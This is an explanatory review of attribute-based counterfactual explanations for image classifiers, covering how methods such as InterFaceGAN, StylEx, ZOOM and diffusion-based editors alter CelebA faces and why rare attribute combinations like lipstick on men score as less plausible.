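# Do attribute-based counterfactual edits stay on the data manifold, and why are attribute combinations less plausible?

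## What is an attribute-based counterfactual, and what does it mean to leave the data manifold?

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's prediction on an input by showing a person a changed version of that input that gets a different prediction. For an image classifier, the change can be to a single attribute, meaning a nameable property of the picture such as lipstick, a beard or blond hair. Someone edits that attribute and runs the classifier again to see whether the label changes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea to machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand an automated decision, contest it, or find out what would change it next time.

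Suppose a classifier labels a face male, then labels it female after an edit adds lipstick. The classifier may well treat lipstick as a sign of a woman. But the editing software could also have smoothed the skin or thinned the eyebrows, so the change in label might have little to do with lipstick. Or the edited face could resemble so few of the training photographs that the classifier's output on it is close to arbitrary, and a poor guide to how it handles ordinary faces.

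The example assumes that the edit flips the prediction, but with real classifiers it sometimes doesn't. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) reports edits to faces under FairFace, a model that predicts perceived gender. One short-haired face kept a moderately confident "male" prediction after makeup was added. On another face, makeup moved the output further towards "male", but the same edit also brightened the lighting, so the makeup's own effect is unknown. There is more evidence that changing hair flips the prediction. The automated search in *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020) repeatedly added blonde hair to male faces to get "female" and darkened the hair of female faces to get "male". Long blonde hair appeared again in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022).

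### The nearest image with another label

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original image, $y'$ for the label wanted instead, and $d$ for some measure of distance between images. The standard definition picks the closest image that gets the other label:

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y',\quad y'\neq f(x).$$

In practice many methods minimise a weighted sum, $\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y')+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x',x)$, where the first term penalises predictions that differ from $y'$, the second penalises distance between $x'$ and $x$, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The sum is easier to optimise, but minimising it does not guarantee that the label flips, as Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*.

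To make an attribute-based counterfactual, the investigator first names an attribute, then an editing method produces a candidate $x'$, and the classifier's output determines whether the candidate counts as a counterfactual. This counterfactual isn't necessarily the nearest one, but the investigator can name the change being tested. Goldwasser and Hooker instead searched for counterfactuals to a gender classifier without choosing an attribute first. In one of their examples, the face whose label changed to woman had lost its stubble and gained lipstick, makeup and arched eyebrows. Because these features all changed together, the example can't show whether lipstick alone would have changed the label.

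In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) list the usual requirements for a counterfactual. Validity means that the prediction changes to the intended one. Its average over many images is the flip rate, which *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) defines as the proportion of samples whose counterfactual changes the classifier's prediction. Proximity means that the change is small. Plausibility means that the result is a realistic member of the data, which depends heavily on who or what is judging. Oueslati and colleagues start with a human judge, then restate the requirement in technical terms: the image must lie within the data manifold and not look like an outlier.

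The formula above contains validity and proximity and leaves plausibility out. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, added it as a further condition, with a probability density as the judge:

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x',x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'\ \text{ and }\ p(x',y')\geq\delta.$$

Here $p(x',y')$ is the joint density of that image and the target label, and $\delta$ is the lowest density that still counts as plausible. They call a solution a $\delta$-plausible counterfactual. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition but measures density within the target class.

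Both versions of the condition refer to the target class, which in the running example is "female". The edited face, with its short hair, heavy jaw and perhaps stubble, must therefore be likely among the images labelled female, regardless of how common men in lipstick are. Adding lipstick alone will often not achieve this, so a search under this condition would go on to change the hair and jaw as well.

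Artelt and Hammer also proved that, under their condition, if a classifier makes no errors on the data distribution, its counterfactuals depend only on the data. Every image that is dense enough in the target class already gets the target label, so the requirement $f(x')=y'$ excludes nothing. This is awkward because two perfect classifiers would receive identical explanations even if one relied on jawlines and the other on lipstick. The same result holds for a single image if the classifier correctly labels both that image and the nearest sufficiently dense image of the other class.

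### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The first formula above describes adversarial examples as well as explanations, as Sevellec and colleagues note when they introduce it. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats this overlap as a paradox, because if the two procedures are formally equivalent, it is unclear why only one of them yields an explanation while the other merely tricks the model. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derived upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

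Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that two properties separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. An adversarial example must be misclassified relative to the true label, but a counterfactual explanation need not be. A counterfactual explanation must also, by definition, be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example can be farther away. In his example, a loan applicant would have got her loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan, which is an explanation she can use. If she instead gets the loan by declaring two more pets than she owns, she has fooled the system, because nothing about her has changed.

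The lipstick example is an awkward case for the first of these tests. The change is visible and has a name, so it does not look like adversarial noise. But a man wearing lipstick is still a man, so a classifier that now outputs "female" has made a mistake, and the edited photograph is a misclassified input on Freiesleben's criterion. It can still be a good explanation, since it may expose the shortcut an auditor is looking for. Whether the output really is a mistake depends on what the label "male" stands for in the dataset.

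### CelebA and its "Male" label

Much of the research on face edits uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs from the internet that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. According to MMLAB, the Chinese University of Hong Kong group that hosts it, CelebA contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with each image labeled yes or no for 40 attributes. The attributes include "Male" and "Wearing Lipstick" but not "Female", so "female" in work on CelebA means that "Male" is marked as absent.

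Liu and colleagues say only that a professional labelling company supplied the CelebA annotations. *Fairness GAN* (2018) relays a fuller account, in which the annotators were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China. Neither paper gives the annotators' instructions. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) finds it unclear whether "Male" refers to sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression, and assumes it means gender expression. It also concludes that annotators applied some of the other labels differently depending on the person's perceived gender. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, treat "Male" as a binary classification that others make from a person's appearance.

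The "Male" judgement is at least consistent. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images. They disagreed on "Male" for 23 images and on lipstick for 133. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset, the original "Male" labels conflicted in 12. This agreement shows that people sort these faces the same way, but not that they sort them by anything beyond hair, makeup and clothes.

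So the claim that "the true label is still male" is weaker than it sounds. If annotators went by appearance, one who saw only the edited photograph might have marked it female, and the classifier would then be reproducing its training labels faithfully. The labels give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Lipstick and "Male" have a correlation of −0.789 in Park and He's audit, and Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, found no attribute more strongly correlated with "Male". Classifiers can also predict the label accurately, since Liu and colleagues' own system already matched it on 98 percent of test images. That is short of the flawless classifier in Artelt and Hammer's theorem, but their local condition probably holds for many individual faces.

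### Near the curve, and thick on the curve

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of nearly 200,000 numbers. A list filled at random looks like static. Photographs of faces are a tiny fraction of the possible lists, and the manifold hypothesis is that they lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. Moving along that surface corresponds to turning the head, changing the light or opening the mouth, while moving off it produces an image that no longer looks like a photograph.

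A two-dimensional drawing can show the difference between leaving the data manifold and moving to a sparse part of it. Each position on a sheet of paper stands for an image, and a long arch drawn on the sheet stands for the manifold. A thousand dots, each standing for a training photograph, lie very close to the arch, with nearly all of them around its two feet and five near the top. The space under the arch is blank because photographs don't fall there. The straight line from one foot to the other runs through this space, which is why averaging the pixels of two faces gives a double exposure rather than a third face. A point at the top of the arch is still on the manifold, although few photographs fall there.

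This is the difference between support and density. The support is the region where data can fall, and the density is how thickly they fall within it. The blank space lies outside the support, while the top of the arch lies inside it at low density. "Out-of-distribution", in the sense of very unlikely under the training distribution, covers both, whereas "off the manifold" properly describes only the blank space. Oueslati and colleagues' technical reading of plausibility conflates the two ideas, but an image at the top of the arch is within the manifold and is also an outlier.

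Artelt and Hammer's threshold has the same limitation. If $\delta$ is high enough to exclude the top of the arch, it also excludes the blank space, and the result doesn't distinguish the two. Finite samples add another difficulty, because with a hundred dots instead of a thousand, the top of the arch might well have been empty and looked just like a gap in the support.

Researchers have disagreed about where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold and what causes them. In Freiesleben's account, Szegedy and colleagues put them in low-probability regions of the manifold, while Tanay and Griffin put them slightly outside the real data, close to a tilted decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the linearity of the models. Ilyas and colleagues attributed them to features in the training data that predict the label well but are fragile, and that people don't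 use. If adversarial examples can occur on the manifold, a counterfactual that stays on it may still not give a meaningful explanation. Goldwasser and Hooker present it as a strength that their own counterfactuals are essentially adversarial examples on the data manifold.

### Artifacts, rarity and impossibility

People who call an edited face implausible can mean different things. They may mean that it has visible artifacts, such as smeared lips or a patch of skin with the wrong texture. These rendering faults can spoil an edit even when its content is ordinary. Oueslati and colleagues show an older method producing glowing, oversaturated teeth when it adds a smile, which is about as common a change as CelebA offers. In the drawing, such an image lies off the arch.

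They may instead mean that the picture is clean but the combination of attributes is rare in the dataset. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a man in lipstick is an example. Actors, drag performers and many other men wear lipstick, so an unedited photograph of one of them is on the manifold. A density model fitted to CelebA would still score it low, because CelebA has few faces like it, while a person looking for signs of manipulation would find none. Both assessments are correct about what they measure, so a report that an edit "lacks plausibility" is hard to use without knowing which assessment it is based on.

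Or they may mean that the content could not occur in the world, however well the software draws it, such as spectacles that pass behind the eyeballs or a chin that is both clean-shaven and bearded. Collecting more data would never supply real examples. Lipstick on a man clearly doesn't belong in this category, since men can wear lipstick.

Published work has confused rarity with impossibility. Oueslati and colleagues tested their method by asking for beards on faces labelled female. In the text they correctly describe this combination as statistically rare in CelebA, but in the caption to their results they call it a "statistical impossibility", although some women do grow beards. They also count it in their method's favour that it returned the faces without beards. The method they compared it with added facial hair with visible artifacts, but those artifacts are a rendering fault, and they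 are no evidence that a clean picture of a bearded woman would lie off the manifold.

Label counts also can't show which combinations are possible, because some labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues estimated that 4.2 percent of the images marked "Male" were mislabelled, and that 57.4 percent of those marked as having a goatee had none. A few percent of errors hardly matters in a large group of images, but mislabelled women could make up a sizeable share of a group as small as "Male" with lipstick.

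## How is an attribute edited, and what is supposed to keep the image realistic?

Most methods edit attributes through a generator, a model trained on many photographs to produce new images, because changing pixels directly tends to produce adversarial noise. If the generator produces only realistic faces, a face edited through it should be realistic too. The methods differ in whether they change the generator's internal code, a list of attribute values it takes as input, or a noisy copy of the photograph.

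### Moving a latent code

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, and the second network learns to tell those images from photographs. Training adjusts the generator until the second network can no longer do this well. The latent space is the space of all latent codes. Nearby codes give similar images, so moving along a path through the latent space changes a face gradually.

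Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, looked for directions in this space that change a chosen attribute. Their method, InterFaceGAN, starts from a finished generator whose codes are 512 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each one with an attribute classifier trained on CelebA. For each attribute they took the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and fitted a linear classifier to the codes of 70 percent of them. This gives a flat boundary through the latent space, with faces in eyeglasses, say, on one side and bare faces on the other. The unit vector $n$ at right angles to the boundary is the attribute's direction, and an edit moves the code along it:

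$$z_{\text{edit}}=z+\alpha n.$$

The generator turns the new code into the edited face. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the attribute and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it. To edit a real photograph, the investigator must first find a code that reproduces it.

The method assumes that a flat boundary separates the two groups. For clear-cut faces, the boundary was over 95 percent accurate for all five attributes that Shen and colleagues tested. Across all the generated faces, accuracy fell to 84.2 percent for gender and 75.3 percent for age.

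The directions also overlap. Those for eyeglasses and for being male had a cosine similarity of 0.52 (0 would mean perpendicular), and adding eyeglasses also changed the apparent age and gender. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses. To correct it, they subtract from one direction its component along the other, which gives $n_1-(n_1^{\top}n_2)\,n_2$. This worked in the original latent space, but not in a second latent space that the StyleGAN generator computes from the first. There, moving along the age direction also added eyeglasses, even though that direction was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction, so the subtraction removed almost nothing.

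Lipstick can also turn up uninvited. Goldwasser and Hooker fitted linear classifiers to the codes of a newer generator, StyleGAN3, and used them to make counterfactuals in the InterFaceGAN manner. In edits meant to change only youth, a woman's hair became shorter, while a man lost facial hair and gained a hint of lipstick. They suspect that their youth classifier confuses being older with being masculine. Because the classifier they were explaining was itself linear in the code, they could calculate the size of the edit instead of searching for it. To move the predicted probability from $p$ to $p'$, the code moves by

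$$\eta'=\frac{\sigma^{-1}(p')-\sigma^{-1}(p)}{\lVert\beta\rVert^{2}}$$

times $\beta$, the vector of the classifier's weights, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An ordinary image classifier has no such formula, and the investigator has to try different strengths.

StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), changes single numbers instead of moving along a direction. StyleGAN2 converts its latent code into a longer list of numbers called style coordinates, and one coordinate often controls one visible feature. The search procedure shifts each coordinate up and down on many images and records the average change in the classifier's output. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images that this coordinate already explains, and repeats. People then look at the results and name what changed. Everyone in the user study who saw the top coordinate for a perceived-age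 classifier used the word "glasses". The drawback is that an investigator can study a chosen feature, such as lipstick, only if a coordinate happens to control it.

StylEx also uses the classifier to train the generator. The generator receives the classifier's output as an extra input, and training penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs on the original image and on its reconstruction. For a classifier of retinal disease, changing up to ten coordinates flipped the prediction on all the test images. When the generator was trained without the classifier, no predictions flipped, because the generator had stopped producing diseased retinas.

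### Generators that take attributes as inputs

AttGAN takes a photograph and a list of attribute values and returns the same face with those values, so an investigator can add eyeglasses by changing one entry. In *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of entries by using gradient descent on the attribute values to bring a classifier's output to a target label while keeping the pixels close to the original. Their classifier predicted "young" or "old". AttGAN also had a young/old input, which they held fixed while the other 12 varied, because otherwise the search would just have aged the face. On three female faces, the search added eyeglasses, among other changes, to get "old". They then checked CelebA and found that eyeglasses were much more common among people labelled old.

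*Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) searches over both the latent code and the attribute values. The classifier predicted "Male", which was also one of the 13 attribute inputs. The update rule does not hold "Male" fixed, so the search could have flipped the prediction by increasing the same property whose prediction it was supposed to explain.

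Liu and colleagues wrote that using a GAN guarantees that the search explores the manifold of meaningful images. Yang and colleagues wrote that generative modelling "guarantees that all created instances are in-distribution samples". Their definition of a counterfactual includes a minimum density, much like Artelt and Hammer's, but the loss they minimise contains only the prediction error and the distance from the starting code and attribute values. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the generator.

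Keeping the image realistic is difficult because separate inputs let an investigator request any combination of attributes, however few examples of it the generator saw in training. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) uses an explicitly simplified causal model of CelebA faces in which blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, a moustache, youth and being male are all independent. Under that model, a face with heavy makeup is as likely to be bald as any other face. These attributes are clearly not all independent in CelebA, given how strongly lipstick and "Male" are correlated there.

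CEM-MAF is a related method, but its attributes are not inputs to the generator. Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, trained a separate classifier $g_i$ for each attribute and used it to score whatever the generator produced. The search looks for a code $z'$, with image $x'=G(z')$, that minimises

$$\gamma\sum_i\max\{g_i(x)-g_i(x'),0\}+\beta\sum_i|g_i(x')|-c\min\{\max_{k\neq t}f_k(x')-f_t(x'),\kappa\}+\eta\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+\nu\lVert z-z'\rVert_2^2.$$

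Here $t$ is the original class and $f_k$ is the score for class $k$. The first term penalises removing any attribute the face already had, since the method is meant only to add attributes. The second discourages adding many of them, and the third rewards a change of class up to a margin $\kappa$. The last two keep the image and its code close to the originals.

How many attributes an explanation changes depends on how the weights are tuned. In one example, a young smiling man was classified as an old smiling woman after the search added brown hair, makeup and bangs. With different weights, adding one attribute to the same photograph changed the prediction to a young man who was not smiling. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) describes tuning CEM-MAF as difficult and computationally demanding. A penalty discourages the search from removing attributes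 but does not prevent it. In another of Luss and colleagues' examples, the edit that changed a woman's classification to male removed her bangs.

The attribute classifiers also limit which changes an explanation can include. A worked example in the AIX360 software edits an image of an unsmiling man so that it is classified as smiling, and the only change listed is "Added High_Cheekbones". None of the example's 12 attribute classifiers detects a smile, so the explanation could not have included an added smile.

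### Gradient steps until the score changes

Counterfactual Attacks, the 2025 method by Goldwasser and Hooker, does without attributes during the search. An encoder $E$ converts the photograph into a code, $z=E(x)$. The method then repeatedly changes the code in whatever direction most increases the classifier's output:

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z)).$$

The method stops when $f(G(z))$ reaches the target score and returns $G(z)$ as the counterfactual. In the CelebA experiments, the target was 0.75 for faces that started below 0.5 and 0.25 for the others. The method has no penalty for distance, so the counterfactual stays close to the original only because the method starts at the original's code and stops as soon as the score reaches the target. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest limiting the number of steps, partly to rule out results too distant to recognise.

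They are more careful than the AttGAN papers about what this achieves, writing that the steps follow the manifold of natural images "presuming that the latent space is a good representation thereof". They also show three CelebA faces for which this assumption fails. Encoding and regenerating the photograph altered one person's profile, another's eyes and another's hair before any search began. Anyone comparing such a photograph with its counterfactual would wrongly attribute the encoder's changes to the classifier. Comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction $G(E(x))$ avoids this, but then the explanation is about the reconstruction rather than the photograph.

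It is also hard to tell afterwards what changed. One of their gender counterfactuals removed a person's hair below the ears, but this was missing from the accompanying list of changes because CelebA has no label for hair length. They propose restricting each step to the directions of labelled attributes, which would make the search much more like attribute editing.

### Adding noise and removing it

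A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, it sees photographs mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying amounts,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where a smaller $\bar\alpha_t$ means more noise. To edit a photograph, a method adds some noise, which wipes out fine detail, and then has the model fill the detail back in while the classifier steers it towards the target label. The assumption is that whatever the model fills in will look like the training data.

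According to *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), DiME was the first method to do this for counterfactual explanations. It removes the noise in many small steps and uses the classifier's gradient to steer them. Classifiers learn from clean images, so DiME has to denoise the image fully before computing each gradient, which makes it slow.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, used the diffusion model as a filter instead. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack on the pixels, but the classifier sees each candidate only after a function $F_\tau$ has added a little noise and removed it again:

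$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\mathcal{L}(f(F_\tau(x')),y')+\lambda\, d(x',x).$$

The filter removes the fine-grained noise that adversarial attacks usually exploit, so the attack has to make changes that survive denoising, such as a different mouth. The filter is also supposed to keep the result on the manifold of the training images. But Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that denoising could change a person's hairstyle when the target attribute was a smile. They added a second stage, which marks the regions that changed most, restores the original photograph everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two.

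FiRe keeps the amount of noise constant. It mixes the photograph with noise 60 to 40, and a network predicts a clean image from this mixture in one step. The classifier's gradient then adjusts the noisy mixture, and the cycle repeats until the target label's probability reaches 0.85, up to a maximum of 15 times. Two masks confine the edit to the regions that most affect the classifier. One controls where the noisy mixture may change, and the other how much of the new image shows in the final picture.

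On CelebA, with smiling as the target, Zeng and colleagues report a flip rate of 100 percent for FiRe, against 97.2 for DiME and 97.6 for the better version of ACE. FiRe also changed an average of 1.71 attributes besides the smile, as measured by an attribute detector, compared with 3.72 for DiME and 2.94 for ACE. This is a clear improvement, but a typical smile edit still changes one or two other attributes unintentionally.

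The amount of noise affects both how often predictions flip and how closely the edited images resemble real ones. On a higher-resolution version of CelebA, 20 percent noise left too little room for change, and 87.3 percent of predictions flipped. At 80 percent noise nearly every prediction flipped, but the FID, which measures how far the statistics of the edited images are from those of real ones, rose from 1.98 at the default setting to 12.6.

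The masks account for much of FiRe's good score. With the same generator and fixed noise, the FID was 19.13 without masks and 3.97 with them. Some of this improvement is surely because a masked image is mostly untouched photograph. FiRe's final picture is a composite of original and generated pixels, so the generator never produced it as a whole. This solves the reconstruction problem outside the mask, but the realism of the join depends on how well the soft edge blends the two parts.

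### One attribute at a time, or several together

StylEx can explain an image in two ways. It can change each coordinate separately and show the ones with the largest effects. It can also combine changes, adding whichever coordinate helps most given those already changed, until the prediction flips. Small effects can add up this way. *Explaining in Style* shows a diseased leaf that needed three changes before the classifier labeled it healthy.

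By changing up to ten coordinates, StylEx flipped 83.2 percent of predictions for perceived gender and 93.9 percent for perceived age, but only 25 percent for cats versus dogs. It had to change 40 coordinates to flip 94 percent of the cat-versus-dog predictions. Changing 40 coordinates at once hardly explains a prediction in terms of attributes, even if each change is visible.

ZOOM searches over all the strengths at once. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, let the user type attribute names, and then used CLIP, a model that links text to images, to turn each name into a direction $\Delta s_i$ among StyleGAN2's style coordinates. The edited image is

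$$\hat{x}=G\Big(s+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\frac{\Delta s_i}{\lVert\Delta s_i\rVert}\Big).$$

Gradient descent adjusts the strengths $w_i$ together to change the classifier's output. Two other loss terms preserve the image's overall structure and the property the classifier is meant to detect, so the method can't flip an eyeglasses classifier just by removing the glasses. After each step, the method clips each strength to a fixed range, because exaggerated edits cause what Luo and colleagues call "synthesis collapse". The limit applies to each strength separately, so the total movement can still grow as the user adds attributes.

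ZOOM measures how far the classifier's output moves on average when only one attribute changes. To test this, Luo and colleagues deliberately trained a biased age classifier on 10,000 young people with bangs and 10,000 older people without them, but only 100 young people without bangs and 100 older people with them. ZOOM correctly ranked bangs as the most influential attribute. The researchers also used CLIP to check whether editing one attribute left the others alone. It mostly did, but this check is not independent because CLIP had also supplied the edit directions.

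For joint edits, they measured the flip rate as they added attributes to the search:

| Attributes in the search | Perceived age | Big lips |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin, pointy nose | 61.95% | 83.47% |
| The same, plus beard | 72.08% | 90.07% |
| The same, plus smiling | 87.47% | 96.27% |
| The same, plus lipstick | 90.96% | 94.07% |
| The same attributes, with 200 search steps | 92.91% | 94.87% |

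Editing more attributes generally flipped more predictions. The flip rate fell slightly when lipstick was added to the search for big lips, but this was probably due to the optimiser, since the larger search could have left lipstick unchanged. The flip rate measures only validity, so a joint edit can score well even if the resulting face looks very odd. A comparison of two optimisers shows some sign of this trade-off. For perceived age, one flipped 67.24 percent of predictions and the other 50.19 percent, but the first produced images much less similar in structure to the originals (0.57 against 0.81, where 1 means identical).

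Luo and colleagues tested realism by asking 34 participants, in two groups, to tell edited images from real ones. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Participants were close to that for animals, but for faces they were right 62.12 percent of the time in one group and 71.79 percent in the other, so the face edits were clearly detectable. The results do not separate joint edits from single ones, so they can't show whether combinations looked worse.

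Luo and colleagues say little about combinations. They write that ZOOM reveals "semantic combinations as outliers where the target model underfits", and they list the generator's difficulty with samples outside its domain as a limitation. Outliers are useful for their purpose. After they trained the age classifier further on such images, the share of ZOOM's counterfactuals that failed to change its prediction rose from 9.04 to 95.65 percent, with no loss of accuracy on CelebA. Outliers are less useful to someone who wants to know how the classifier handles ordinary faces, particularly if the generator may have failed instead of the classifier.

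### Why a generator does not guarantee a plausible image

The range of a generator is the set of all images it can produce. An edited image can stay within this range and still be off the data manifold, because real generators also produce unrealistic images. Shen and colleagues collected 4,000 visibly faulty faces from their generator's output and labelled them by hand. They also found a direction in the latent space that repairs such faults, so an edit that moves a face in the opposite direction can introduce them. Some unrealistic images may be unavoidable. A generator is a continuous function on a latent space without gaps, so its range has no gaps either. If real images form separate clusters, the generator must also produce images that lie between them.

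The range also leaves out real images. The retinal generator that produced only healthy eyes is an extreme case, because no search through it could show what disease looks like. When Shen and colleagues tried to reproduce photographs with an older face generator, it tended to turn an East Asian person into a Western one. Editing through such a generator may produce a realistic face of somebody else. StylEx's training penalty helps a little by encouraging reconstructions that get the same classifier output as the original, but two images can get the same output and still look different.

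The generator's training data also matters. ZOOM's face generator was trained on FFHQ, a collection of faces from Flickr, while the classifiers ZOOM tested were trained on CelebA. A face could therefore be typical of FFHQ and still be unlike anything in CelebA.

Large edits also produce codes that practically never occurred in the generator's training. Shen and colleagues calculated that a random code lies more than 5 units from an attribute's boundary less than once in a million draws. Past that distance, their edited faces no longer looked like the same person. Checking the code's overall length would not reveal this problem, because a typical code of 512 numbers has a length of about 22.6, and moving it 5 units in a perpendicular direction only increases that to about 23.2.

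Even if a generator's range matched the data manifold exactly, an edit could still produce a rare combination of attributes, because the range would include a man in lipstick as well as a woman in lipstick. Keeping edits away from rare combinations requires a further constraint, on density or on the causal relations between attributes.

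## Why are combinations of attributes usually less plausible than single edits?

CelebA has fewer photographs of blond men than of men, and fewer than of blond people. The same is true of any two attributes $a$ and $b$, because every image that has both is also an image that has each:

$$P(a\text{ and }b)\leq\min\{P(a),P(b)\}.$$

This inequality doesn't compare one edited face with another, so it's a weaker explanation than it seems of why a face should become less plausible as an investigator edits more attributes.

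Plausibility here means density, and label counts can estimate part of it. Each image $x$ has exactly one set of attribute values, $a(x)$, so its density splits into two factors:

$$p(x)=P(A=a(x))\;p(x\mid A=a(x)).$$

The first factor is how common the image's set of attribute values is, so a rare combination lowers it. The second is how typical the image is among images with the same values, and rendering faults lower it.

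### Counting pairs in CelebA

If two attributes were independent, the probability of finding them together would be the product of their separate probabilities. Lift compares the actual probability with that product:

$$\text{lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(a\text{ and }b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}=\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}.$$

A lift of 1 means the attributes are independent, while a lift below 1 means they are negatively associated, so the pair is rarer than expected from their separate frequencies.

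CelebA's training split has 162,770 images. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark for removing concepts from a vision model's internal representations, give the number of images with each attribute. There are 24,267 with blond hair and 68,261 marked "Male". Independence would predict

$$\frac{24{,}267\times 68{,}261}{162{,}770}\approx 10{,}177$$

images with both. The actual number is 1,387, according to Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, who used this pair to test whether hair-colour classifiers rely on gender. The lift is therefore 0.14. Blond hair appears in 2 percent of the images marked "Male" and in 24 percent of the others. The inequality alone would have allowed any number of blond men up to 24,267, so the shortage comes from the negative association.

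Lipstick with a beard is much rarer. CelebA has a "No Beard" label, which 26,991 training images lack. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that 99.91 percent of the 76,437 images with lipstick have this label. That leaves about 69 images with both lipstick and a beard, compared with about 12,700 if the two attributes were independent.

For lipstick and "Male", the count follows from the correlation of −0.789 that Park and He calculated over the whole dataset. For two yes-or-no attributes with frequencies $p_a$ and $p_b$ and correlation $r$, the number of images with both is

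$$n_{ab}=N\left[p_a p_b+r\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)\,p_b(1-p_b)}\right].$$

Of the 202,599 images, 95,715 have the lipstick label and 84,434 are marked "Male". The formula gives about 545 images with both labels, or between 520 and 570 allowing for rounding in $r$. If the labels were independent, about 39,890 images would have both. A count of 545 would mean that 99.4 percent of lipstick images show someone labelled female, which is consistent with the share of 0.99 reported in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019).

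The table includes two more pairs that are rare in CelebA and two that are common. Its count of men with heavy makeup comes from *Bias Mimicking* (2022), which found only nine in the test split. The count for smiling and high cheekbones comes from the same formula as the count for lipstick and "Male".

| Pair | Images searched | Expected if independent | Actual | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moustache, not male | 162,770 | 3,857 | about 3 | 0.001 |
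| Heavy makeup, male | 19,962 | 3,124 | 9 | 0.003 |
| Lipstick, beard | 162,770 | 12,675 | about 69 | 0.005 |
| Lipstick, male | 202,599 | 39,890 | about 545 | 0.014 |
| Blond hair, male | 162,770 | 10,177 | 1,387 | 0.14 |
| Smiling, high cheekbones | 202,599 | 44,443 | about 78,900 | 1.8 |
| Moustache, male | 162,770 | 2,785 | about 6,639 | 2.4 |

Park and He grouped CelebA's attributes by how strongly they correlate. One group contained lipstick, heavy makeup, blond hair, earrings and the absence of a beard, and another contained "Male", moustaches, goatees, baldness and neckties. Every rare pair in the table combines an attribute from one of these groups with an attribute from the other, or with the absence of an attribute that defines its own group. An edit that adds any attribute typical of one group to a face from the other is therefore likely to produce a rare combination.

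Facial hair is also rare with some hair colours. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) kept only the 23 attributes that occur more than 500 times with each of black, blond and brown hair, which excluded moustaches, goatees, sideburns and baldness.

CelebA isn't unusual in this respect. *CAST* (Robbins, Zhou and colleagues) reports a correlation of −0.769 between lipstick and being male in WebFace42M, another face dataset. However, the attribute labels came from software, which can exaggerate associations it has learned. The correlation between heavy makeup and lipstick is 0.934 in those labels, compared with 0.802 in CelebA's.

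### Labelling errors in small groups

When few images have a particular combination of labels, most of them can be mislabeled. *Generative Models of Visually Grounded Imagination* (2017) shows all nine images it found in CelebA that are labeled "Bald" but not "Male", and none of them is of a bald woman. The percentages from Zaigrajew and colleagues imply about 14 such images in the training split, so the nine may not be all of them. Still, the label counts suggest that CelebA contains a few bald women, when it may contain none.

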